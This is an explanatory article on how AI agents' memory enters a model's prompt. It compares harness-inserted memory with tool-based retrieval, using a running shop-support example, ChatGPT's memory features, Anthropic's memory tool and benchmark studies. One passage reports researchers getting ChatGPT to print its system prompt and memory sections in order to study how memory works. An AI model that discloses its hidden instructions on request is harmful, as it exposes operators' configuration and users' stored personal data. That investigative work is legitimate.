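# Agent memory: fetching it with tools or placing it in the prompt

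## What is agent memory, and how does it reach the model?

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps, together with software that carries out the actions the model selects. Agent memory is the information the agent has from earlier steps or tasks, such as a customer's request from last month or a code change that broke the build on Friday. The model retains nothing after it finishes producing text, so anything the agent seems to remember is stored outside the model and returned to it as text.

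The software can place the stored text in the model's input before the model starts, or the model can request it while working by producing a call that the software carries out. Most working agents do both. The choice affects cost, accuracy, and how easily a person can later find out what was in the model's input when the agent acted.

### Calls, tokens and the context window

Engineers call the surrounding software the *harness*. It sends text to the model and acts on the reply, and each such exchange is a *call*. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (2023), an early attempt at a common vocabulary for agents, describes language models as stateless, meaning that they "do not persist information across calls".

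With commercial interfaces too, the model's only record of a conversation is what the prompt contains. OpenAI, which makes the GPT models, says in its guide to conversation state that each text generation request is independent and stateless, so a developer who wants a conversation has to send the earlier messages with each new one. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives an example in *Using the Messages API*. A request containing only the greeting "Hello, Claude" comes to 12 input tokens. The follow-up request, which contains that greeting, the model's reply and a new question asking for a description of language models, comes to 30. In that example the developer has typed in the model's earlier reply by hand, which the interface allows.

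A *token* is the unit in which models read and write, usually a short word or a piece of a longer one. The *prompt* is everything the model receives in one call, and the *context window* is the largest number of tokens that one call can hold, including the model's output. According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, the developer's standing instructions (the *system prompt*), every message, every tool result and the tool descriptions all count towards the limit. Most current Claude models have a window of one million tokens, and the others have 200,000. If the prompt alone exceeds the window, the interface returns an error.

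For a single short conversation, a harness often sends the model everything. But an agent that serves thousands of customers will soon have more history than any context window holds, even one of a million tokens, which fits several long novels. Developers also pay for input tokens each time they send them, and Anthropic warns that accuracy and recall degrade as the token count grows, an effect engineers call context rot. Some part of the system therefore has to choose what to send.

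OpenAI and Anthropic now offer to store the conversation on their own servers, so the developer sends only the new message. The model is still stateless and processes the earlier messages again with each request, so the prompt is as long as before. When a developer chains responses together, OpenAI bills all the previous input tokens in the chain as input again. OpenAI's stored conversations have no fixed expiry date, while Anthropic's equivalent, still in beta, expires five minutes after the last request.

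### The tool-call loop

A model that only produces text cannot open a file or query a database. To give it that reach, the developer adds *tools* to the request. Each tool has a name, a description and a specification of the arguments it takes. Anthropic's *How tool use works* sets out the loop that follows:

1. The harness sends the user's message together with the tool definitions.
2. The model responds with a structured block that names a tool and gives arguments for it, and then stops.
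3. The harness runs the operation, for example a file read or a database query.
4. The harness sends a new request, which contains the original messages, the model's response and the output of the tool.
5. The model continues from there. If it produces another tool call, the loop goes round again. Otherwise it has usually finished its answer.

Step 4 is an ordinary stateless call. The tool's output reaches the model as text in the prompt, like everything else, and it normally stays there because the harness sends it again with every later call in the conversation. A note that the model fetched on the second call is part of the history by the third. The two arrangements differ in how text *first* enters the prompt, and this difference can be hard to see later.

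Hildenbrand, Diel and colleagues (2026) write in *Practical Assessment of Agentic Systems in Acoustics* that the harness assembles the context at each step of the loop, and that the model cannot access information outside that context. Even a perfectly accurate customer record has no effect on an answer unless some part of the system puts it in the context for that call.

### Writing, managing and reading

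Memory needs more than storage, and several surveys divide the work in nearly the same way. *A Survey on the Memory Mechanism of Large Language Model based Agents* (2024) separates writing, management and reading. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, use the terms formation, evolution and retrieval. Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, treats the three as a loop and writes it as two equations, which in slightly simplified notation are

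$$a_t = \pi(x_t,\ R(M_t, x_t),\ g_t)$$

$$M_{t+1} = U(M_t, x_t, a_t, o_t, r_t)$$

In the first equation, the model π produces an action *a* at step *t* from the current input *x* (such as a user's message or a tool's output), what the reading operation *R* retrieves from the memory store *M*, and the agent's current goals *g*. In the second equation, the operation *U* then updates the store using the input, the action, the feedback *o* from the environment and any reward signal *r*.

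*U* both writes and manages memory. Du argues that in a well-designed system it not only appends entries but also merges duplicates, resolves contradictions and deletes. It may also generalise. In Du's example, an agent that handles returns condenses hundreds of single requests into the rule that customers whose goods arrived damaged within the past seven days can have an express replacement. Du considers this step fragile in current systems, which mostly rely on rules written by developers or on periodic summaries by a model. The equations also show a feedback loop in which what the agent reads affects what it does, and what it does affects what it writes, so one bad entry can distort many later steps.

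*What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) describes one example, mem0, a widely used open-source memory framework. After each session, a first model call extracts facts from the conversation. A second compares each new fact with the five most similar stored facts and chooses whether to add, update, delete or do nothing. When a question arrives later, the software finds the five most relevant facts, and a third model call uses them to answer. The three calls are independent, and each has its own prompt.

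mem0 searches its stored facts using *embeddings*, lists of numbers that a smaller model computes from text so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The software computes an embedding for the question and picks the stored facts whose embeddings are closest to it. A language model therefore helps write and manage the memories and uses the retrieved facts, but it does not choose which facts to retrieve.

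### Storage and delivery

People often describe an agent's memory by where it is stored, such as in a vector database or in files, but this doesn't explain how the stored text gets into the prompt. *From Storage to Experience* (Luo, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses one symbol for the whole repository and another for the portion that the agent retrieves at a given step. Only the retrieved portion can influence the answer. Du likewise treats the physical form of the store and the control over it as separate dimensions, and suggests that control, meaning who decides what to store, retrieve and discard, may be the most consequential dimension and the least discussed.

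The two arrangements differ on this second question. *In-context memory* is stored information that the harness puts into the prompt without a request from the model. *Tool-based retrieval* is stored information that enters the prompt only after the model calls a tool to fetch it. Neither definition mentions the kind of storage, and almost any store can serve both:

| Where the information sits | In-context: the harness places it | Tool-based: the model calls for it |
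|---|---|---|
| A text file | The harness loads the whole file when the session starts | The model calls a read tool with the file's path |
| A database of customer records | The harness looks up the customer who has logged in and inserts the record | The model calls a query tool with the customer's number |
| A collection of notes with embeddings | The harness searches with the user's message and inserts the closest matches | The model calls a search tool with a query that it has composed |
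| A log of old conversations | The harness inserts a summary | The model searches the log for a keyword |

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, uses both methods with files on the same disk. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* explains that the harness puts files named CLAUDE.md into the prompt at the start, while the model finds and opens other files with search commands as it needs them.

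In *automatic retrieval*, the left-hand entry in the third row, the harness runs a search before the model answers and puts the results into the prompt. It is in that column because the model neither requests the search nor chooses the query, although most engineers would simply call it retrieval. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey of multi-agent systems, notes that when a system writes retrieved memories directly into the prompt, the agent has no control over what arrives or when. Hildenbrand and colleagues, whose study excludes memory across sessions, make a similar distinction for reference documents. A retrieval module inserts passages without the agent's involvement, whereas a document that the agent retrieves itself enters the context only if the agent decides to read it.

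One drawback of this grouping is that it puts a rule file, which is identical on every call, with search results, which change with each message and are harder to predict. Where predictability matters, automatic retrieval needs separate treatment.

A system prompt may instruct the model to check its memory files before doing anything else. This is still tool-based retrieval, because no memory enters the context until the model makes the call, and a model can fail to follow the instruction. Retrieval is also still tool-based when a model has been trained to manage its memory through tool calls. Du describes one such system from 2026, Agentic Memory, whose developers used reinforcement learning to teach a model when to store, retrieve and discard memories.

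Within each arrangement, systems also differ in when they retrieve memories. Hu and colleagues note that some retrieve only once, at the start of a task. Others retrieve at intervals or at every step. According to *SemaClaw* (2026), a paper on harnesses for personal agents, most production systems retrieve at the start and again later through the agent's own tool calls.

Information can also be stored in the model's weights, the numbers set during training. A developer can change that information only by training the model again, and a harness can't fetch it or insert it into a prompt, so it isn't part of the comparison.

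Harnesses supplied memory to models before models fetched it with tools. In 2020 Lewis and colleagues introduced retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program searched a collection of documents and passed what it found to a text generator. The collection held reference material, and the search ran without a tool call from the model. Researchers then began storing agents' own experiences. Generative Agents, from 2023, simulated a town of 25 characters and selected each character's memories by scoring them for recency, importance and relevance. MemGPT, from the same year, gave the model tools to search and edit its own memory store. Anthropic's memory tool, released in 2025 alongside Claude Sonnet 4.5, keeps memories in ordinary files.

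### A running example

Suppose an online shop runs a support agent whose memory store holds two notes about customer 4417. The first records that the shop gave her 60 days to return any purchase, instead of the standard 30, after a delivery arrived damaged in March. The second records that she wants to be contacted by email, not phone. In June, 45 days after receiving a kettle, she opens a new chat and writes, "Can I still send the kettle back?" The agent should tell her that she can and offer to confirm the details by email.

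With the simplest form of in-context memory, the harness recognises her login and copies both notes into the prompt along with her question. The model can answer in one call, but it also receives both notes when she only wants to know the shop's opening hours.

With automatic retrieval, the harness searches the store using her message. The refund note is about returning goods, so it probably ranks high. The contact note has nothing to do with kettles or returns, so it may not be retrieved. Du identifies this as a general weakness, since the user's immediate message is often a poor search query. For example, someone may ask "Why did that crash?" when the useful record is a log from two sessions earlier. In her case, the model would handle the refund correctly but might then offer to phone her, because nothing in the prompt would indicate that a second note exists.

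With tool-based retrieval, the first prompt contains her question and the definition of a tool that reads customer notes. The model calls the tool with the number 4417, the harness returns both notes, and the model answers on the second model call. The model could also skip the lookup, since the standard policy seems to settle the question. It would then tell her that the 30 days are over, without having read the note that grants her 60.

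## How does memory placed in the prompt work?

With in-context memory, the support agent can't skip looking up the customer's notes, because they are already in the prompt. But another part of the system has to choose the text before the model starts on the question. Harnesses do this in several ways, often combined, that differ in who writes the text, how often it changes, and what information about the original events is left out of the prompt.

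### The full transcript

The simplest harness keeps every message, tool call and tool result in order and sends the whole list with each call to the model. This transcript serves as the memory, so nobody has to write memories separately. The harness appends each new item as it arrives, so the transcript is always current, and it is complete as long as the conversation fits in the context window.

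A complete record also contains the mistakes. If a customer gives the wrong order number and corrects it two messages later, both numbers stay in the prompt, and the model has to work out which one is correct.

A transcript kept in the prompt can outgrow the context window. An agent that adds 2,000 tokens at each step fills a 200,000-token window in about 100 steps, and a coding agent that opens long files fills it much sooner. The harness can drop the oldest messages, but those often contain the user's explanation of the task. It can also delete old tool results but keep the calls, so the prompt still shows which files the model opened and the model can open them again. Chat products usually begin a new conversation with an empty transcript, so keeping the transcript in the prompt carries little from one conversation to the next.

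### Compaction

Compaction replaces older conversation with a summary. When the number of tokens nears the limit, the harness asks a model to summarise the conversation. The next prompt contains the system prompt, the summary and usually the last few messages word for word. According to Anthropic's post on context engineering, Claude Code's summary keeps design decisions and unresolved bugs and leaves out redundant tool output. The agent continues with that summary and the five files it used most recently.

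A model writes this text, and it changes only when the conversation fills up again. The risk is that the model has to choose what to keep before anyone knows what will matter. Suppose a customer mentions early in a long chat that she has thrown away the kettle's box. A summary might reduce this to "customer wants to return a kettle". If the shop accepts returns only in the original packaging, the agent will approve a return it should have questioned.

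Repeated compaction loses more detail, because each new summary condenses the previous one. If a detail has a 90% chance of surviving each of five independent rounds, its chance of surviving all five is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. A summary can also add something the customer never wrote, and later calls then include the false statement without the original messages that would contradict it. Some harnesses therefore keep the full transcript on disk, where the model can search it with a tool.

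### Rule files

People usually write rule files such as AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md by hand, though they may ask a model for a first draft. A typical file lists the command that runs the tests, the project's naming conventions and the folders the agent should leave alone. When a session starts, the harness looks for a file with the expected name and copies its text into the prompt ahead of the user's request.

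The whole file goes into the prompt, but the file contains only what somebody thought to write down. If a code change broke the build on Friday, a rule file will help on Monday only if someone has added a line about it. Old lines stay until someone removes them, so an agent may keep running a test command that the team replaced months ago. A harness that reads the file only at the start of a session will also miss any edits made during it.

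The harness adds memory to the prompt without checking whether it is relevant to the request. The model receives a rule about database changes even when the user asks it to fix a spelling mistake, and the rule takes up tokens on every call. The model also may not follow a rule in the prompt, so a developer who wants to stop an agent from deleting a folder needs a restriction in the harness or the operating system.

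### Profiles

A profile is a stored description of a user that the harness adds to new conversations, whatever they are about. It may be a list of separate facts or a few paragraphs of prose.

There are two common ways to write a profile. During a conversation, the model can add a line when the user mentions something that seems worth keeping. This preserves most of the user's wording, but the list grows and old entries come to contradict new ones. Or a background process can read past conversations and rewrite the whole profile. That can remove contradictions, but each rewrite may drop a detail or change its meaning, as compaction does. Either way, a profile usually omits the conversation behind each statement, so the model can't tell a firm preference from a passing remark.

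### Automatic retrieval

A harness that retrieves automatically first divides the stored material into items, such as single facts or paragraphs, and computes an embedding for each. When a message arrives, the harness does the following:

1. It computes an embedding for the message.
2. It compares that embedding with those of the stored items and gives each item a similarity score.
3. It ranks the items by score.
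4. It copies the top *k* items into the prompt, where *k* is a number that the developer has chosen.

The usual similarity score is the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings:

$$\text{sim}(q, d) = \frac{q \cdot d}{\lVert q \rVert \, \lVert d \rVert}$$

Here *q* is the embedding of the message and *d* is the embedding of a stored item. The top of the fraction multiplies the two embeddings number by number and adds up the products. The bottom divides by the lengths of the two vectors, so only their directions affect the score. A score of 1 means the vectors point the same way, and a score near 0 usually means the texts have little in common.

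Real embeddings contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but this example uses three invented numbers for each text. The kettle question is (0.8, 0.6, 0), the note about the 60 days is (0.6, 0.8, 0) and the note about email is (0, 0.28, 0.96). Each vector has length 1, so the score is the sum of the products of the numbers in matching positions. The note about the 60 days scores 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96, and the note about email scores 0.6 × 0.28, or about 0.17.

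With *k* = 1, the model receives only the refund note, and with *k* = 2 it also receives the contact note. Many harnesses also set a minimum score, and a minimum of 0.5 would exclude the contact note even with *k* = 2. In mem0, *k* is 5.

No value of *k* suits every message. Five notes are too many for a question about opening hours and too few for a complaint whose history spans eight notes. The score also ignores time. If one note records that a customer prefers the phone and a later one that she prefers email, both will score about the same for a question about how to reach her. Generative Agents, the simulated town, dealt with this by adding two scores to relevance. The recency score decayed with the time since a character had last retrieved the memory, and the importance score was a rating the model gave the memory when the harness stored it.

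Retrieved notes also change far more often than a profile or a rule file. A profile may stay the same for a week, but the search runs again with each new message, and slightly different wording can change which notes it returns.

### An assembled prompt

For customer 4417, a harness that combines a rule file with her order record and both notes might send the model this text:

```
INSTRUCTIONS
You are the support agent for an online shop. Answer the
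customer using the information below. Today is 16 June.

SHOP RULES (file: returns.md)
- Customers can return a purchase within 30 days of delivery.
- An exception in the customer's notes overrides this period.

CUSTOMER 4417 (found from her login)
- Latest order: kettle, delivered 2 May.

NOTES ON THIS CUSTOMER
- March: a delivery arrived damaged. She now has 60 days to
  return any purchase.
- Contact her by email, not by phone.

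MESSAGE
Can I still send the kettle back?
```

The prompt contains everything the model needs. The kettle arrived 45 days ago, the exception gives her until 1 July, and the last note covers how to confirm the details. The capitalised headings are just the developer's choice, and the model processes the whole prompt as one sequence of tokens.

Small changes to the memory would change the answer. Without the second shop rule, the prompt would contain two return periods and no statement of which one applies. A profile that condensed the March note to "has flexible return terms after a damaged delivery" would lose the number 60, and the model would have to guess whether 45 days is within the terms.

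### ChatGPT: from saved memories to dreaming

ChatGPT has used both ways of writing a profile. Its first memory feature, saved memories, launched in April 2024, according to OpenAI's June 2026 post *Dreaming*. The model wrote these memories during a conversation, usually after a strong cue such as a request to remember a trip to Singapore in July.

Willison (2024), in *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*, had already described the mechanism that February, from instructions he got the model to reveal. The model had a tool called "bio", and whatever text it sent to that tool appeared in later conversations in a part of the prompt called the model set context. ChatGPT therefore needed a tool call to write its memories but not to read them. OpenAI's original announcement, also titled *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*, warns that deleting a chat does not delete the memories made from it.

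OpenAI now compares this system to a person who took a few notes and forgot everything else. Entries went out of date, and Thurrott's *OpenAI is improving how ChatGPT’s memory works* quotes OpenAI admitting that they could contradict one another. One outside analysis, *How ChatGPT Memory Works* (2025), found that ChatGPT did only minimal checks for duplicates and contradictions before saving an entry.

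In April 2025 OpenAI added a second source, a setting called "Reference chat history". It used the first version of what the company calls *dreaming*, a background process that reads past chats and curates memories from them without the user asking. Christina Wadsworth Kaplan, who leads personalisation at OpenAI, gave an example in Axios' *ChatGPT keeps having more memories of you* (2025). A nurse had recommended four vaccinations for her trip, and ChatGPT recommended a fifth based on lab results she had uploaded earlier.

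The same process can bring in unwanted details. In *I really don't like ChatGPT's new memory dossier*, Willison (2025) asked for a picture of his dog in a pelican costume. The image included a large sign he hadn't requested for Half Moon Bay, where he lives. When he asked why, ChatGPT mentioned his earlier references to the town. A model's explanation of its own output is weak evidence, but the profile Willison later extracted contained his location. He also had to repeat an experiment on whether a model could identify where a photograph was taken, because his chat history revealed the answer.

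OpenAI says Dreaming was not good enough to work alone in 2025, so saved memories stayed in use alongside it. Dreaming V3, which OpenAI launched on 4 June 2026, is the foundation of the whole system. It combines information from many conversations and revises it as time passes. In OpenAI's example, the memory "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026" once the trip is over. Without that change, a user back home in California who asks which takeaways are still open gets a list of restaurants in Singapore.

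This kind of rewriting assumes that the user followed through on their plans. If the user cancelled the trip without telling ChatGPT, the revised memory would be false, and it would look more certain than the original plan. OpenAI does not describe a check for such cases.

The new profile is prose instead of a bulleted list, as The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* reports. Depending on the plan and region, it can also draw on stored files and connected services such as Gmail, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*. Users can review a summary of the profile, and some can switch back to the older list. OpenAI doubled memory capacity for paying users, according to its release notes (OpenAI, 2026), and cut the computing needed to serve free users to about a fifth. The rollout began with paying users in the United States and later reached more countries and plans,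 as Kosmo's *Neue Memory-Funktion* reports.

ChatGPT does not keep every detail of past chats, so OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* advises people to use saved memories for anything they want ChatGPT to always remember.

### What OpenAI's figures measure

Press reports disagree about how much the 2026 version improved factual recall, meaning how often ChatGPT correctly uses a fact about the user when a question requires it. They agree that the new system scores 82.8%, but some start from 41.5% and others from 67.9%. The two baselines belong to different systems. OpenAI's post compares three, and The Decoder gives a score for each year:

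| Year | System | Factual recall |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Saved memories alone | 41.5% |
| 2025 | Saved memories with the first version of dreaming | 67.9% |
| 2026 | Dreaming V3 | 82.8% |

The June 2026 relaunch therefore improved on the system it replaced by 14.9 percentage points. The 2025 version had brought a larger gain of 26.4 points, so the doubling from 41.5% reflects two years of work. The relaunch still cut failures by almost half, from 32.1% to 17.2%.

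*ChatGPT can now remember better* (Arora, 2026) uses the 67.9% baseline and also reports that the score for following preferences rose from 55.3% to 71.3%, and the score on questions where the passage of time affects the answer rose from 52.2% to 75.1%. Both starting scores presumably come from the 2025 system as well. The time-sensitive score rose most, as expected from a redesign aimed at stale memories.

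OpenAI ran all of these tests on its own product, and they apply to the paid Plus and Pro plans. The recall test uses prompts that need a remembered fact and scores answers on whether they use it correctly. It would not detect a mistake like the sign in Willison's picture, where ChatGPT should not have used memory at all.

### How ChatGPT's memories enter the prompt

OpenAI has disclosed only an outline of how ChatGPT's memory works. An older version of its help page, preserved on a mirror site as *Memory FAQ*, describes saved memories as context that ChatGPT always considers. For chat history, OpenAI writes that relevant information "may be added" to new conversations, as custom instructions are. According to the current help page, ChatGPT does not search a user's history for every response, but looks for relevant context when this is likely to improve the answer.

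That leaves open how Dreaming V3 supplies the profile to the model. The harness might insert the whole profile at the start of every chat, select parts of it for each message, or let the model request the parts it needs. OpenAI's statement that ChatGPT decides what is relevant is consistent with all three. The company also has not published the profile's length or its position in the prompt.

In May 2025, security researcher Johann Rehberger asked ChatGPT to print its system prompt and published the results for the 2025 version of its memory in Embrace The Red's *How ChatGPT Remembers You*. The prompt had six sections on the user. One listed saved memories with their dates. Three others held notes on preferred response styles, highlights of past topics and facts about the user, most with a confidence label, which was always "high". A fifth covered about 40 recent chats and included everything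 the user had typed but none of ChatGPT's replies. The last contained technical data such as account age and screen size.

Rehberger had expected ChatGPT to search old conversations. He asked three times about specific one-off chats from about a year earlier, and ChatGPT had no record of them. He concluded that it probably couldn't search the history and that OpenAI updated the profile separately. Willison had also guessed that there was a search, but changed his mind after reading Rehberger's findings. A month before Rehberger, *How ChatGPT Memory Works* had inferred that ChatGPT did retrieve from past conversations, in addition to using a profile and very recent messages.

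Rehberger's three failed attempts don't rule out a search, because one that works poorly would give the same result. Printed prompts are also imperfect evidence, since the model may invent parts of them. Rehberger's copy listed three "memory-wipe events" that had never happened. Willison's extract has the same headings, but he had named them in his request. Its contents are stronger evidence, because they included the age of his account in weeks and the exact version of his phone's software, which a model could hardly guess. The harness was therefore very likely inserting a profile in 2025, but it is much less certain that it was doing nothing else.

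In January 2026 ChatGPT's paying users gained a way to find details in any past chat. Tech Edition's *ChatGPT gains full chat history search for Plus and Pro users* attributes this to a tool called PersonalContextAgentTool, which ChatGPT calls when a question depends on the user's history. The tool's name comes from an outside observer's post on X. The release note quoted in Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT’s improved memory makes it feel way more personal* confirms the improvement but does not mention a tool. If the report is right, ChatGPT has combined the two arrangements since January, with the harness supplying a profile and the model requesting searches.

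## How does memory fetched by tool and identifier work?

Unlike ChatGPT's profile, which the model receives automatically, files stored with Anthropic's memory tool stay out of the prompt until the model retrieves them by path. According to *Memory tool*, Anthropic's developer documentation, the model works with the `/memories` directory through six commands, which the developer's own software carries out.

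### One exchange with the memory tool

Take the prompt for customer 4417 from the previous section, remove the two notes about her and add the memory tool. The shop's rules, the kettle's delivery date and her question stay in the prompt. The exchange then runs like this:

1. The harness sends the prompt, and the model responds with a `view` command for the path `/memories`.
2. The shop's software finds the folder that belongs to the logged-in customer and returns a list of its files with their sizes.
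3. The model responds with a second `view` command, for `/memories/customer_notes.md`.
4. The software returns the text of that file, with a number in front of each line.
5. The model answers that she can return the kettle until 1 July and offers to confirm this by email.

The list in step 2 might look like this:

```
4.0K   /memories
1.0K   /memories/customer_notes.md
2.5K   /memories/past_orders.md
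```

At that point the prompt contains the two files' names and sizes, but not their text. The model has to choose which file to open by its name. The sizes show roughly how much text each file would add. If a file is longer than 16,000 characters, `view` cuts it off, and the model can ask for the rest by line range.

Anthropic describes `/memories` as a prefix that the developer's software maps onto real storage, such as a folder for each user or keys in a database. In this example, the software uses the login to select the folder, so the model never receives another customer's file names. If all customers shared one directory, the first list could be thousands of lines long. The list goes only two levels down, so the model doesn't see files in a deeper folder until it views that folder.

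Step 1 doesn't depend on the model's judgement. When a request includes the memory tool, Anthropic's interface adds an instruction to the system prompt that begins "ALWAYS VIEW YOUR MEMORY DIRECTORY BEFORE DOING ANYTHING ELSE", so even a question about opening hours would trigger the directory listing. The instruction also tells the model to record its progress as it works, because the context window might be reset at any time. Step 3 does depend on the model's judgement, because the instruction doesn't specify which file to open, or whether to open one at all. A model can also ignore the instruction, and a later section covers skipped lookups.

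### The six commands

| Command | What it does | What causes an error |
|---|---|---|
| `view` | Lists a directory, or shows a file or some of its lines | The path does not exist |
| `create` | Writes a new file | The file already exists |
| `str_replace` | Replaces a passage with new text, or deletes it if the call supplies none | The passage is missing, or occurs more than once |
| `insert` | Adds text after a given line | The file does not exist, or the line number is out of range |
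| `delete` | Removes a file, or a directory with everything in it | The path does not exist |
| `rename` | Renames or moves a file or directory | The new path is already in use |

The developer's application runs these operations on its own storage, so it can refuse paths outside `/memories`, limit file size, or remove sensitive data before writing. If the model misspells a path, it receives a message that the path does not exist and can view the directory and try again.

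The `create` command makes a new file, and developers can choose whether it overwrites an existing file or returns an error. Claude receives a description in which the command overwrites, but Anthropic's reference behaviour is to return an error. Suppose customer 4417 moves house and Claude creates `customer_notes.md` with only her new address. Overwriting the existing file would lose her 60-day exception, which returning an error would prevent.

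None of the six commands searches the text inside files. That hardly matters with two files, but with several hundred, the model would have to choose files by name or open them one by one unless the developer adds a search tool.

Anthropic has published one measurement of the memory tool's effect, an internal test on multi-step search tasks reported in the launch announcement, *Managing context on the Claude Developer Platform*. The memory tool combined with context editing, which clears old tool results from the prompt, improved performance by 39% over a baseline. Context editing alone improved it by 29%, so adding the memory tool improved performance by roughly 8% over context editing alone. The announcement gives neither the baseline score nor the number of tasks.

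### Four ways to address an item

The memory tool identifies a file by its exact path. Other systems let the model search by keyword or by meaning. Some searches return only identifiers, which the model then uses in a second call.

| Method | What the model needs first | How it typically fails |
|---|---|---|
| Exact path or key | The identifier, letter for letter | A forgotten or misspelled key returns nothing |
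| Text match | A word or phrase from the stored text | The entry uses a synonym |
| Similarity search | A description of the subject, in any words | A similar but wrong entry ranks higher |
| Search that returns identifiers | A search term, then an identifier from the results | The excerpt leaves out something important, or the model never opens the entry |

A path and a key are much the same thing. *Distilling Feedback into Memory-as-a-Tool* (2026) describes its memory as a key-value store whose keys are file paths. The model can copy a key from a list or an earlier message, or work it out from a naming rule. The instructions in *Evaluating Memory Structure in LLM Agents* (2026) give each person one file, named after the person in lower case with underscores, so a question about Johnny Fisher gives the model enough to find `entities/johnny_fisher.md`. If the question calls him John, the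 rule gives the wrong path. The failure is visible because the software reports that no such file exists, but the model may treat this as proof that the agent has no record of him.

Text match finds entries that contain a given string. The usual tool is grep, a command that prints every matching line. In the customer's notes, a search for "return" finds the 60-day exception, but a search for "refund" or "kettle" finds nothing. *GrepSeek* (2026), a paper on training an agent to search with such commands, describes failures caused by spelling differences and missing accents. It also describes a case in which searching for an exact name found the right entry after similarity search had mixed up two similar names. BM25, a ranked version of text match, puts entries higher when they contain the search words often and when those words are rare elsewhere, but the words must still match.

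With similarity search, the model can write "how long does she have to send things back?" and find the exception without using any of its words. Similarity is calculated as in automatic retrieval, but the model writes the query and can try another if the results look wrong. The search returns the closest entries even when none of them is right. Suppose the store holds notes on every customer, and customer 4471 once had 90 days to return a damaged toaster. That note reads almost the same as the one for customer 4417, and the swapped digits may barely change the embedding. The agent would then offer the wrong customer's terms without any error message.

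Du, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *A-RAG*, built a system that searches first and reads later. They divided a document collection into chunks of about 1,000 tokens and gave the model three tools. Keyword search and semantic search return the identifiers of matching chunks with the sentences that matched, and a third tool fetches a whole chunk by its identifier. If the model requests the same chunk twice, the tool returns a short notice instead of the text. Keyword search scores each chunk *c* against a list of keywords *K*:

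$$\text{score}(c, K) = \sum_{k \in K} \text{count}(k, c) \times |k|$$

The count is the number of times keyword *k* occurs in the chunk, and |*k*| is the keyword's length in characters. Du and colleagues give longer words more weight because they are usually more specific, but customer numbers are specific even when they are short. With the keywords "4417" and "delivery", a chunk that contains her number twice and "delivery" once scores 8 + 8 = 16. A chunk about someone else that contains "delivery" three times scores 24 and ranks above it.

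The excerpts are a second weak point. A search for "60 days" would show the sentence that grants the exception but not a following sentence that gives its end date, 31 May. The model has to fetch the full chunk to find that date.

### Text match or similarity search?

*Is Grep All You Need?* (Sen, Kasturi and colleagues, 2026) compared grep with similarity search on 116 questions from LongMemEval, a benchmark about long chat histories, using ten combinations of model and harness. When the search results went directly into the prompt, grep scored higher in all ten. The smallest gap was 76.7% to 75.0%, a difference of two questions, and the largest was 86.2% to 62.9%.

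They attribute this to the answers often being exact dates, counts or phrases from the chats, which favours text matching, and they don't claim that grep is better in general. Their own harness, Chronos, places 15 results from a similarity search in the prompt before the model makes its first call, which may have helped its grep runs. The ranking also changed between experiments. In the first, Claude Opus 4.6 in Chronos scored 93.1% with grep and 83.6% with similarity search. In a second experiment, again with the complete history, similarity search led by 92.2% to 89.7%.

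Other studies remove one search method at a time from a system that has several. *MemPro* (2026) lets the model search by keyword or by similarity, or fetch a memory by its page number. On LoCoMo, a benchmark of long conversations between two people, the system with GPT-4o-mini scored 84.93% with all three methods, 72.25% without keyword search, 82.57% without similarity search, and 84.37% without page numbers. Du and colleagues found that similarity search mattered more than keyword search on MuSiQue, a set of questions that each require several facts from a document collection. Removing similarity search lowered the score from 74.1% to 69.4%, while removing keyword search lowered it to 72.6%.

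The material probably explains much of this difference. People in a chat tend to repeat names and dates exactly, whereas a question that links several documents may share few words with the passages that answer it. The size of the loss also depends on the rest of the system. An AI agent revised MemPro's code over 15 rounds with all three search methods in place, so the code may have come to rely on keyword search more than another design would.

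*Agent Zero Memory* (2026) reports much smaller differences for Zhu and Wu's own system on all 500 LongMemEval questions. The system scored 95.2% with similarity search and grep together, 94.0% with similarity search alone and 93.6% with grep alone. Each score comes from a single run, and the last two differ by only two questions. Zhu and Wu attribute most of the accuracy to how the system organises its memories, but they didn't test it without that organisation.

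The safest choice for a developer is probably to offer both text match and similarity search. Text match handles order numbers and names, while similarity search handles paraphrases, and a model that gets nothing from one can try the other. Some harnesses are built around text match and file reading, such as DCI-Lite, which a later section compares with other arrangements.

### TA-Mem: a choice of lookups

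In *TA-Mem*, Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2026) designed a memory system in which the model chooses a type of lookup for each question. Before any questions arrive, another model call divides the conversation wherever the topic changes. For each part, it writes a summary and extracts keywords, people, facts, dated events and a topic tag. The database stores these with the original messages, as one memory page per part.

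The model that answers questions has ten lookups, which fall into four groups:

- Key lookup returns the pages that match a given person, tag or keyword exactly.
- Similarity search returns the pages whose events, or whose facts, come closest to a query. Yuan and colleagues set the number of results to five.
- Profile lookup returns all the events or all the facts recorded for one person.
- Key lists show which names, tags and keywords exist in the database.

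The last group addresses the main weakness of key lookup. Yuan and colleagues found it hard for a model to produce the exact word the database uses, since the same idea has many wordings. They therefore let the model see the available keys and prompt it to check them if a lookup returns nothing. In the shop, the model could look up customer 4417 as a person and receive both of her notes, including the one on email that a search about returns would miss.

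After each result, the model either makes another lookup or answers, up to a limit of seven rounds. It used 2.71 rounds on average. It mostly searched events for questions about time and facts for open-ended questions.

The accuracy results are more mixed than the paper's summary of them. Yuan and colleagues ran TA-Mem on LoCoMo with GPT-4o-mini and compared it with seven other systems by F1 score, which measures an answer's word overlap with the reference answer. TA-Mem was clearly ahead on questions about time, with 55.95 against 48.93 for mem0, the next best. Either mem0 or MemoryOS scored higher on each of the other three types of question. TA-Mem narrowly led on two of those three by BLEU-1, another measure of word overlap. It used 3,755 tokens per question, about twice as many as mem0.

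The paper doesn't test the system with some of the lookups removed, so the lead on questions about time could come from letting the model choose among lookups or from using a database that attaches a date to every event.

### Pointers to large outputs

An identifier can also stand in for data that the model doesn't need to read in full. *Sharing State Between Prompts and Programs* (2025) borrows the terms "passing by copy" and "passing by reference" from programming. Passing by copy puts the data into the prompt, so the prompt grows with the data. Passing by reference gives the model an identifier a few digits long, however large the data is, and the model inspects only the parts it needs.

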